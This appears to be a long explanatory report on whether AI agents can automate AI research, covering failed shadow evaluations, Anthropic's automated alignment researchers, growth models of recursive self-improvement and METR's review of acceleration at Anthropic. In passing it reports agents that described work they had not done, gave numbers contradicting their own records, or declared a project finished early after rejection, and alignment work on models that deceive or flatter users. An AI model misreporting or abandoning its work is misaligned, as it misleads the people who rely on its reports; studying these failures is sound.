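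The agents could have afforded bigger tests. The two runs used $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000 budgets, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. One agent declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its AI reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models are poor at estimating how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text about people, who work far more slowly.

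The agents also got plenty of criticism from their AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper and the conference's review form. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems that Africa and Nguyen later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which made the papers more honest but no more interesting. The reviews listed serious faults alongside trivial ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. Both agents also cited a much more lenient verdict from an outside reviewing tool.

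The agents had good evidence that their papers were bad and enough time to start again. They could have given the problem to a subagent that knew nothing about the failed approach, but they lacked the judgement to see that they should start again. Some of the researchers attribute this to a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became fixated on an idea and couldn't reason their way out of it.

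### What two cases can show

A better scaffold might have fixed these problems. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* article, reports that some experts blamed a lack of guardrails and thought a stricter scaffold would solve part of the problem. The scaffold bug forced the tables agent to restart 14 times and the personas agent five times, and they lost some memory of their work each time.

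Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the tables project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own scaffold. A program restarted this agent with a fresh review whenever it stopped early. The agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. It found real data, whereas the Claude agent had mostly used artificial changes. But its experiments were again too small, and it made no new contribution. Because two companies' models failed in two scaffolds, OpenClaw is less likely to have been to blame, though this is only one extra run.

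The judges were not neutral either. They knew that an AI had written the papers, they had already answered the same questions in their own way, and several are co-authors of the study. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who conceived the project, are known for arguing that runaway self-improvement is unlikely. They discuss this in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* and say they want people who disagree with them on the core team for future evaluations. The judges' complaints are specific enough that bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, but it could explain why a paper got a 1 rather than a 3.

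The study also had no human comparison, so we don't know how well a capable researcher new to the topic would have done in six days. The original authors had months and much more computing power. A graduate student might well have written a paper that deserved rejection too, but probably wouldn't have stopped seven hours early with most of the budget left.

### What peer review has accepted

Other researchers have sent AI-written papers to conference reviewers who didn't know which papers came from an AI. The best-known example involves the AI Scientist, a system the Tokyo company Sakana AI introduced in 2024. It comes up with an idea for machine learning research, runs the experiments, writes the paper and reviews it. A second version, from 2025, worked without the human-supplied code templates that the first version used.

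The Sakana team submitted three papers by this second version to a workshop at ICLR 2025, another major AI conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold and the other two fell short. The team withdrew the successful paper, as agreed in advance. Workshops publish smaller and more preliminary work than the main conference, so their reviewers accept papers that the main conference would reject. In March 2026 *Nature* published a paper about the upgraded system, but that reflects the journal's judgement of Sakana's research and doesn't show that the AI Scientist can write papers for *Nature*.

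Zochi, an AI system from the company Intology, had a paper accepted to the main conference of ACL 2025, a leading venue for language research. The standard for acceptance there is higher, but people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

Conference reviewing is also very inconsistent. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again. So a weak paper can be accepted by luck, especially if a developer submits several. If each of three papers has a 15% chance, the chance that at least one is accepted is 39%. Sakana reported all three of its results, but a company that publicized only its acceptances would seem much more successful than it was.

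Reviewers tend to find AI-written papers correct but unoriginal. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes agents that chose their own questions and wrote five papers. Two AI models then reviewed each paper twice. Their average scores were 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness, but 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. In most reviews, the models judged the paper good enough for a workshop, but they never clearly recommended one for a main conference.

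A much larger experiment had a similar result. Over 12 weeks, 936 agents wrote 936 studies, mostly about language models. People provided the hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers (Maier, 2026, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*). The agents' studies scored higher than recent human papers on rigor and clarity, but only 20% introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers (Times Higher Education, *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*). Without human direction, the agents tended to study small models and minor variations on existing benchmarks. AI judges did at least some of the rating and may have their own biases about what counts as new.

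### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Agents have done much better when given a score to improve. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a team of AI agents work on how to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. The problem matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic started with nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 and gave each one a place to run code and access to a shared forum for results.

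Their score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Here the teacher is the weak model's score, the student is the score of the strong model that learned from the weak one, and the ceiling is the strong model's score when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a PGR of 0.5 means the student is 70%.

*Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports that human researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 in seven days, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days at a cost of about $18,000. In the example above, those scores would correspond to 64.6% and 79.4%. However, the agents' method may not carry over to real products. *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production*, an online summary of the project, reports that the method worked on small models but produced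 a statistically insignificant gain of half a point on a Claude model that Anthropic sells.

In August, Anthropic's researchers gave agents a broader task. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten ways in which models misbehave, including deceiving users, flattering them and giving in to attempts to get around their safety training. For each, agents searched the literature, proposed a training method and tested it. The best methods greatly reduced the target failure while mostly preserving general capability. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't trained for, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

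The researchers also gave 28 experienced people up to eight hours to design methods for the same benchmarks, and the agents' best methods did better than theirs. The comparison with this human baseline was unequal because the people proposed methods in one shot, while the agents could test and revise their ideas. The agents' best methods also benefited from selection, since the highest scorer among many methods will usually beat a single attempt.

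Giving the agents the human ideas as a starting point didn't improve their results. When testing takes little effort, a good initial idea may not help much, because an agent can soon find one that works just as well.

### Who supplies the score

The agents in the August study used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that failed both shadow evaluations, so the difference in results can't be due to a more capable model.

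Part of the explanation is that the standards were different. Anthropic's agents had to beat people who had worked for up to eight hours, while the agents in the shadow evaluations had to satisfy experts who had spent months on the question. If the experts had judged the August methods as conference papers, they might have found many faults.

The more important difference is probably who decided what counted as progress. In the August study, people had already chosen the failures and the benchmarks that measured them. Anthropic explains that fixes were tested against an objective benchmark rather than judged by a fallible human. An agent with poor judgement about which ideas were promising could still succeed, because a bad idea got a low score and the agent could try another.

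The personas agent had to invent its own measure and chose to count words from a list. After that, more experiments could only give it a more precise score on a bad measure. The tables agent had to decide which changes in the data were realistic enough to test, and mostly used artificial ones. Research judgement consists of making decisions like these, and in a benchmark they are already made for the agent.

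Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, give more evidence that agents struggle to do this themselves. Scientists at US national laboratories chose 15 follow-up projects from their own unpublished work, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing, and wrote down the conditions a good paper had to meet. Nine leading agents each attempted all 15 projects. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

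*Beyond fabrication* (2026) used a strict test. GPT-6 Astra graded the papers, and a paper had to meet every criterion at a stage to pass it. A paper with a 90% chance of meeting each of 20 independent criteria would pass only about 12% of the time, so the failures don't mean that 114 papers were mostly fabricated. It is harder to explain why Kirgis and colleagues found so little misreporting. They had told the main agent to check its subagents' work carefully, which may be why.

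### A missing ability or a late one

At first sight, these cases support the stronger version of Walsh's objection, that skill at improving AI lags behind skill at other tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 can do much of an AI researcher's work but can't do AI research well on its own. Research judgement seems to be a separate skill that doesn't automatically come with good engineering.

But the agents that Kim and colleagues tested also failed at physics and chemistry. If agents have equally poor judgement in plasma physics and in AI, then open-ended research of any kind is hard for them, and improving AI is not a special case. Good's argument would still work for a future system with sound judgement in general. The cases count against the view that high benchmark scores show that such a system already exists.

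Other results fit Walsh's distinction better. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch experiment in which leading models, including Opus 4.8, played a complex board game 30 times and didn't improve, even though they could keep notes on what they learned. The team also asked Claude Fable 5, a newer model, to improve the scaffold after some failed practice runs. It made broad changes based on a single example, much as the research agents had done, and didn't fix the main problems. In this case, a model's poor judgement hindered its attempt to improve an AI researcher.

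Even so, the ability may be developing later than the others. In practice runs, Opus 4.8 wrote clearly worse papers without extended reasoning, so using the same model better already helps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also estimates that the company's agents succeeded on 35% of research tasks that take people four to eight hours in October 2026, up from 13% in March. However, many of these tasks involve little judgement, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that agents still struggle to plan experiments. Nobody has yet repeated shadow evaluations over several generations of models, which would show whether judgement is improving and how fast.

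It could stay behind for some time, because companies train their models heavily on tasks that a program can score. AI reviewers might score the work that a program can't. They rejected both bad papers in the shadow evaluations, but there were no good papers, so we can't tell whether they recognized bad research or would have rejected anything. In the experiment with 936 agents, reviewers missed flaws when they only read a paper but caught them when they ran its code. Running the code can't show whether a question was worth asking, though. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that when a task is vague and hard to supervise, people and agents may both miss the same errors and become confident in a wrong result. Training a model on such reviewers' verdicts would teach it to produce research that looks good to them.

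How much this slows AI progress depends on how much of the work needs judgement. Suppose agents make the tasks that a program can score 100 times faster and leave the rest unchanged. If scorable tasks take up half of the total time, research goes only about twice as fast. If they take up 90%, it goes about nine times as fast. AI as Normal Technology argues that gains on scorable tasks will make AI more efficient but won't produce explosive progress. Kirgis and colleagues are more cautious and accept that open-ended research may not be essential for improving AI. Most recent gains might have come from the kind of steady tuning that agents already do well.

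## The record of training methods: does each gain cost more research than the last?

Even if an AI could do every part of AI research well, including the parts that need judgement, progress could still slow down if each improvement took more research than the last, as Allen and Greaves predict in their argument for a "complexity brake". That wouldn't rule out an intelligence explosion, because the AI doing the research would be improving too. The outcome depends on whether the problems get harder faster than the AI gets better at solving them.

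### Three toy cases

Another of Walsh's arguments against runaway growth is that a system could improve itself forever without getting very far. If each gain in intelligence is half the last, Walsh points out, the total never gets past double:

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2.

The limit depends on the first gain, which is 50% here. With a first gain of 100%, intelligence would still have a ceiling, at triple its starting level. Walsh's evidence for falling gains is that AI systems have often progressed quickly at first and then run into great difficulties.

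Yampolskiy replies that shrinking gains don't always add up to a finite total. The harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, grows without limit, but very slowly. After n terms the total is roughly ln n + 0.58, so it takes 12,367 terms to pass 10. If each term were a generation of AI that took a week to build, passing 10 would take 237 years.

Generations might also get shorter. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes the time each trip around the feedback loop takes as a neglected parameter. If each generation took half as long as the last, infinitely many generations would take only twice as long as the first. Yampolskiy's series would then grow without limit within that time, while Walsh's would still stop at 2.

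The futurist Ramez Naam made a different argument in 2014, which the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes and criticizes. If designing a mind of intelligence N takes work proportional to N², an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it can do twice the work. Since √2 is about 1.4, it can design a mind 1.4 times as intelligent as the team, which is only 70% as intelligent as itself.

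This calculation contradicts its starting point, because by the same rule the team, with an intelligence of 1, could only have designed a mind of intelligence 1, yet it built one of intelligence 2. In a follow-up post, Naam supposes instead that an intelligence of 1 can create an intelligence of 2. If difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence being designed, the generations then go 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, approaching 4. Each AI designs something better than itself, so the 70% figure is wrong, but Naam is still right that intelligence doesn't grow without limit.

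*Complexity no Bar to AI* objects that Naam assumes fixed resources, though a capable AI could acquire more computing power. It adds that a good approximate solution is often far easier to find than a perfect one. Naam also calculates as if each generation designed its successor from scratch, whereas engineers start from the previous design and what they learned building it.

### The growth model

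Economists who study innovation use a model in which earlier research stays useful. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply a version that Charles Jones published in 1995 to AI. Let A be the efficiency of AI methods, so that when A doubles, it takes half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. Let R be the amount of research effort. Then

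growth rate of A = R^λ · A^(−β).

λ (lambda) measures how much extra research effort increases progress. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles progress. It is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. β (beta) measures the complexity brake, or how much harder progress gets as methods improve. If β is 0, there is no brake.

For A to keep growing at a steady percentage, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. Research effort therefore has to double β/λ times for each doubling of efficiency. Economists usually turn this ratio over and call it the returns to research effort:

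r = λ/β.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) explain that doubling the research input multiplies the output by 2^r. Doubling cumulative research doubles efficiency if r = 1 and quadruples it if r = 2.

Now let AI do all the research on a fixed number of chips. When methods become twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Doubling A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), and so each doubling takes

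2^(β−λ)

times as long as the one before.

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, then r = 1.5, and each doubling takes 87% as long as the last (a factor of 2^(−0.2)). If the first takes a year, the tenth takes about three and a half months, and all ten together take 5.8 years. Mathematically, infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years, but physical limits would stop the process first.

If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.75, and each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. The tenth takes three and a half years, and all ten take 20 years. Research gets harder in both examples, but its difficulty grows faster than the AI improves only in the second. Naam's squared difficulty corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 2, or r = 0.5. If each generation can build on earlier work, intelligence in his example rises in a straight line, neither exploding nor levelling off at 4.

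The model probably oversimplifies by jumping from slowing growth to infinite growth as soon as r passes 1. Forethought argues that reaching infinity in a finite time is harder than recent economic models imply, and that growth rates between these extremes have been neglected. For example, if successive doublings took a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, growth would be faster than exponential, but efficiency would never become infinite because the times form the harmonic series, whose sum has no limit.

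We also might not notice when the loop became strong enough to sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI, like the one epidemiologists use for diseases, that compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly progress gets harder. When it is above 1, improvements amplify one another. The number can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid while the number is still below 1. It doesn't have to pass 1 at any particular level of capability.

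### Ideas that get harder to find

The best-known evidence on β comes from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020), who measured how much research it took to keep several technologies improving. New Things Under the Sun's *Innovation (mostly) Gets Harder* describes their results. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, but the research effort behind this, measured as research spending divided by researchers' wages, has grown nearly 20-fold since 1971. For corn and soybeans, research grew sixfold on a broad measure and more than 20-fold on a narrow one, while yields kept rising at the same rate. Steady research was enough to keep cotton and wheat yields growing steadily for long periods.

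Thorstad cites these findings as evidence against an intelligence explosion. If good ideas keep getting harder to find, he argues, the fast growth that an explosion requires would be very difficult to sustain. He also points out that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear improvement in games such as chess and Go.

In the growth model, r can be well above 1 even when returns to research are falling. In 45 years, transistor counts doubled about 22 times while research effort doubled a little over four times, so r for chips was about 5. Over a similar period, corn yields a little more than doubled while research effort went through about two and a half to four doublings, depending on the measure, so r for corn was roughly 0.3 to 0.5. Research became much harder in both fields, but if each could have put its own gains back into research, progress would have accelerated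 in chips and not in corn.

Thorstad's point about games depends partly on the rating scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds.

Still, Thorstad is right that past growth is a poor guide to what a loop would do. Engineers had to design each better chip, and they needed factories as well as ideas. An r above 1 also has to last for many doublings to cause an explosion, and nothing in the model guarantees that it will.

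### Estimates for AI software

Each gain in training methods almost certainly takes more research than the last. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the time needed to train a network to the level of GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Meanwhile, staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year.

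To estimate r, they divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. They assume that both have tripled every year, which makes r equal to 1. But they also collect other estimates of how fast efficiency has grown. If research inputs tripled a year in every case, these give very different answers:

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last |
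|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5× | 0.4 | 6.5× |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5× | 0.8 | 2.3× |
| Pretraining, the figure Cunningham and colleagues use | 3× | 1.0 | 2.0× |
| The whole process of making a model | 3.5× | 1.1 | 1.8× |
| The whole process, a newer estimate | 10× | 2.1 | 1.4× |

We can't tell from the published estimates whether r is above or below 1. Research inputs are also uncertain. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute that runs its internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has recently grown much faster than threefold a year, r is lower than these figures suggest, unless efficiency has grown faster too.

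AIDE², a system that spent eight days rewriting a research agent, provides a small record of how difficulty rises. Srikanth and colleagues report that the seven accepted rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The first two took six attempts in total, and the other five took 79, or about 16 each. The last 14 attempts produced no accepted rewrite. The same commercial agent proposed every rewrite, so the researcher was constant while the problem got harder, which is close to measuring β alone. With only seven successes, though, some of the pattern could be luck.

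According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, two other economists, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, found that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of it has cost more than the last. They fitted their own model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an intelligence explosion less likely but, as chips show, doesn't rule one out.

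Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that software improvements would be enough to sustain accelerating progress if people did nothing to slow it. It also considers two other feedback loops, one through better chip designs and one through more chip factories. The high returns in chip research suggest that the chip-design loop could be powerful, but it would be slower than the software loop because new chips have to be manufactured before they can be used for research.

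### How strong the loop is now

An AI that does all the research is still hypothetical. To describe the present, Cunningham and colleagues replace the assumption that R rises in proportion to A with a measurement. The loop sustains itself if

r × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1.

One estimate from Epoch's data is that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a measure of capability. If r = 1, those points have to double research effort for the loop to sustain itself, which means roughly 15% more research effort per ECI point.

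This approach avoids the problem Chalmers had with units of intelligence. Rescaling the index to double every model's gain in points would halve the research each point adds, so the product would stay the same.

The evidence suggests less than 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies hadn't shown that AI sped up engineers at all. By April 2026, Anthropic's own engineers were reporting that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and they note that people's work is only part of what goes into research. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. In their model, these figures give the loop the following strengths:

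| Gain in research productivity over 16 ECI points | Gain per point | Strength of the loop (above 1, it sustains itself) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 2% | 0.14 |
| 2× | 4% | 0.28 |
| 4× | 9% | 0.56 |

For the loop to sustain itself, productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post from September 2026, Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, that means researchers have become only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. Much of the disagreement could therefore come from how much AI is helping researchers now. Naam has reason to think it is helping less than the benchmarks suggest. Working without help, OpenAI's models finished research tasks that take a person under 15 minutes only 86% of the time. By contrast, METR's tests suggest that leading models can reliably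 complete programming tasks that take people hours, though Naam grants that the two kinds of task aren't directly comparable.

The result also depends heavily on r. If methods have been improving tenfold a year, r is 2.1, and a fourfold gain in productivity gives a loop strength of about 1.2, which would mean the acceleration is already sustaining itself. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call its calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

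The 9% is an average over more than a year and is probably rising. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, since neither early model was useful for research. A loop that is too weak today could therefore become strong enough even if r stays the same.

### Many copies or faster ones

The growth model treats research effort as one quantity, but a company with better AI can run more copies of it or run it faster, and these may not be equally useful. With λ = 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make only ten times as much progress, because they get in one another's way and try the same ideas.

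Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that the returns to running agents in parallel fall even faster than this kind of model assumes. Extra agents help a group solve many problems sooner but do much less to help it solve harder ones, and the gains may stop altogether. He admits there is little experimental data. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the researcher Nathan Lambert similarly expects more agents and computing power to bring more loss and repetition. He thinks the complexity brake will strongly counterbalance AI's help.

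The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion, argues the opposite. He says AI already works about ten times as fast as people and doesn't need nights or weekends off, so one automated researcher could do around 50 times as much in a week as a human. A single faster researcher doesn't duplicate anyone's work, so λ matters less when researchers work faster than when there are more of them. Patel also thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI improved very quickly once it could practice on problems whose answers a computer can check. The comparison is reasonable for tuning code, but the rejected papers in the shadow evaluations suggest that answers are much harder to check in open-ended research.

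### Scarce computing power

AI research uses a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its 2024 research compute on experiments and the rest on the final training of its models. If AI supplied unlimited researchers but the number of chips stayed the same, the researchers might have little to do.

How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can substitute for experiments. Let L be the amount of thinking, E the amount of experimental computing, and start both at 1. If they substitute for each other moderately well, research effort might be

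R = √(L · E).

A hundredfold increase in thinking then gives ten times the research effort. Since research now rises only with the square root of A, the loop needs r to be above 2 instead of above 1, even if AI does all the thinking. If thinking and experiments are poor substitutes, research effort might instead be

R = 2 / (1/L + 1/E).

In that case even infinite thinking would at most double the research effort, and no value of r would be enough for an explosion. New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* (2022) explains a similar result by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Automating invention leads to runaway growth if machines do all of it, but growth stays steady if the parts that machines can't do are important enough.

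Nobody knows which formula is more accurate. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out in 2025 by looking at how AI companies responded to changes in the relative cost of researchers and computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

Better methods could also ease the bottleneck by reducing the computing power that experiments need. Training a network to the level of GPT-2 now takes a tiny fraction of the time it took in 2019. This helps only if small experiments are informative about large models. In the table of efficiency gains, progress was much faster for the largest models (2.5 times a year) than for small ones (1.5 times), which suggests that many improvements only help at a large scale. If so, AI researchers might find excellent methods that no company has enough chips to use. But perhaps researchers found methods that suit large models because companies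 kept buying more chips. If chips became scarce, researchers might look for different methods.

The number of chips isn't fixed, either. More capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues show that this second loop could add to the first. It is slower and depends on electricity, investors and local politics. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data center projects.

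### Spurts and narrow skills

Even a loop that sustains itself for a while may eventually stall. Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI could cause a "growth spurt" by improving only some parts of the process. A kernel that already runs at 50% of its chip's maximum speed can at most double in speed, however good the AI tuning it is. Other parts of training have improved by factors of hundreds and may continue to do so, but if AI can't help with those, they soon account for nearly all the remaining cost. For the same reason, making a kernel 23% faster produced only a 1% saving for Gemini.

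The loop also needs only the skills that speed up AI research. Cunningham and colleagues separate these narrow skills from the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy, and they think the narrow skills are more likely to accelerate first. Chalmers noted that a system doesn't have to be good at everything to start a loop. In Cunningham's model, its successors don't have to be either, and they might be better mainly at improving training code. The search for more efficient methods would then speed up without a similar acceleration in medicine or law. The narrow loop might still lead to broader progress if it produced, for example, a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

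AI companies could settle much of this dispute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly give some teams more researchers and others more computing power, then compare how much progress each makes. That would be expensive. Giving teams extra AI agents instead of people would cost less. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much faster they would go with twice the staff, with twice the computing power, and with both.

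## METR's 2026 review of AI-driven progress at Anthropic

Economists need to know how much AI already speeds up AI research to estimate how strong the feedback loop is now. Until late 2026, almost all the public figures came from the AI companies, and outsiders could not check them. On November 5, METR published an estimate that its own researchers had made inside Anthropic. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that its use of AI probably caused most of the speed-up.

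### Eleven weeks of internal data

METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an online summary, puts their combined effort at about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed around 15 staff. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of the data it saw, which included test scores for unreleased models, records of how training methods had improved, computing power, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analyzing data.

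In return, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR kept the right to disclose any redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material, which they did. The public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Anthropic said this was to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

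METR didn't base its conclusion mainly on the published numbers, so readers have to trust its judgement about evidence they can't see. METR admits that the public has to do this more than is ideal. It also says that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other researchers might have reached a different conclusion from the same data.

### Where "twice as fast" comes from

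The main public evidence is METR's graph of Anthropic models' scores over time on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the slope before and after October 2025 and found that the later slope was 1.9 times as steep, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data included three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026 according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

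Taking the hidden evidence into account as well, METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Most of the project's staff accept the estimate of two, but the team still disagreed, according to METR's statement in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report. METR had considered a marked acceleration unlikely because research gets harder and progress depends heavily on computing power.

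The ratio depends as much on the earlier, slower period as on the recent, faster one. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, replots METR's graph and gives the recent trend as 29 points a year, which is 1.9 times a baseline of 15 points but only 1.4 times a baseline of 21. METR lists reasons to think that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that the gap may exist because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models are too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Across METR's alternative analyses, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

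A jump in scores could also look like a steeper slope. In 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models above Opus, previously its largest. thezvi thinks that someone looking only at released models could argue that scores rose sharply with Mythos and then continued at the old rate. Todd, writing before METR's review in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought it was too early to tell and that a jump in computing power might explain Mythos. METR argues against a jump being the whole explanation. dprkay finds that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well.

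The difference matters because spending more on one model can give a company a jump that may not happen again. If AI were speeding up the research that produces better AI, progress should stay faster after the jump. It still does in dprkay's version, but the speedup is smaller than in METR's.

AECI also consists of tasks that are easy to check. Companies can most easily train their models on such tasks, and AI researchers can most easily tell whether a change has improved performance on them. So the index might be rising twice as fast while research judgement improves no faster than before. METR gives this as a reason its estimate could be too high, but also notes that AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

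### Ruling out computing power

The large increase in Anthropic's computing power between 2024 and 2026 doesn't by itself explain why progress sped up. If computing power had quadrupled every year both before and after October 2025, it would have contributed the same amount to each year's progress. For computing power to have caused the acceleration, it would have had to start growing at a faster rate. METR saw Anthropic's figures for training compute and says it is confident that faster compute growth didn't cause the acceleration.

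In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez says that a hiring spree, a large amount of new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but can't explain why it has lasted. METR guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this figure very uncertain and thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

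The main rival explanation is that Anthropic caught up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, points out that the best scores on the public Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024. That was when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's models caused that change. Anthropic's models showed no similar speed-up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement roughly doubled. Because the two speed-ups were about the same size, Anthropic's could be a delayed benefit of the same training method.

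This explanation weakens the argument from persistence. OpenAI's faster progress also lasted, and AI agents in 2024 were too weak to have caused it, so a new training method can raise the rate of progress for a long time. METR saw Anthropic's records on reinforcement learning and may have a good answer. But Anthropic redacted the reasons for the 80% figure, so outsiders can't check whether METR's evidence rules out a late start.

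If Anthropic got a one-time benefit from reasoning models, its progress should continue at about the new rate or slow down, but if AI is doing more of the research with every generation, the rate should keep rising. A year of data probably isn't enough to tell which is happening, particularly since the newest models matter most and there are only a few of them.

Other inputs may have grown faster as well. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) cites an analysis by Garicano and Imas, the economists who found that AI research is getting more expensive. They think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much came from AI. This is consistent with METR's finding about training compute, since a company can also spend more on experiments, data or running thousands of agents.

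### Bottlenecks

METR found no sign that limits on algorithmic improvements, data, or computing power for training and experiments would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It also saw no strong diminishing returns. If the complexity brake had been close to outweighing the extra help from AI at Anthropic, METR might have expected to see signs of this.

But METR isn't confident in this assessment, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the assessment. Twelve months is also a short period, and in the growth model, research can become much harder without any visible slowdown, as long as the amount of research grows quickly enough. METR still concludes that there is a significant risk of progress speeding up further.

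### How much faster would researchers have to work?

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wasn't part of the project and hasn't seen the unredacted report. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than two. Her argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it, she uses 2 to 3.
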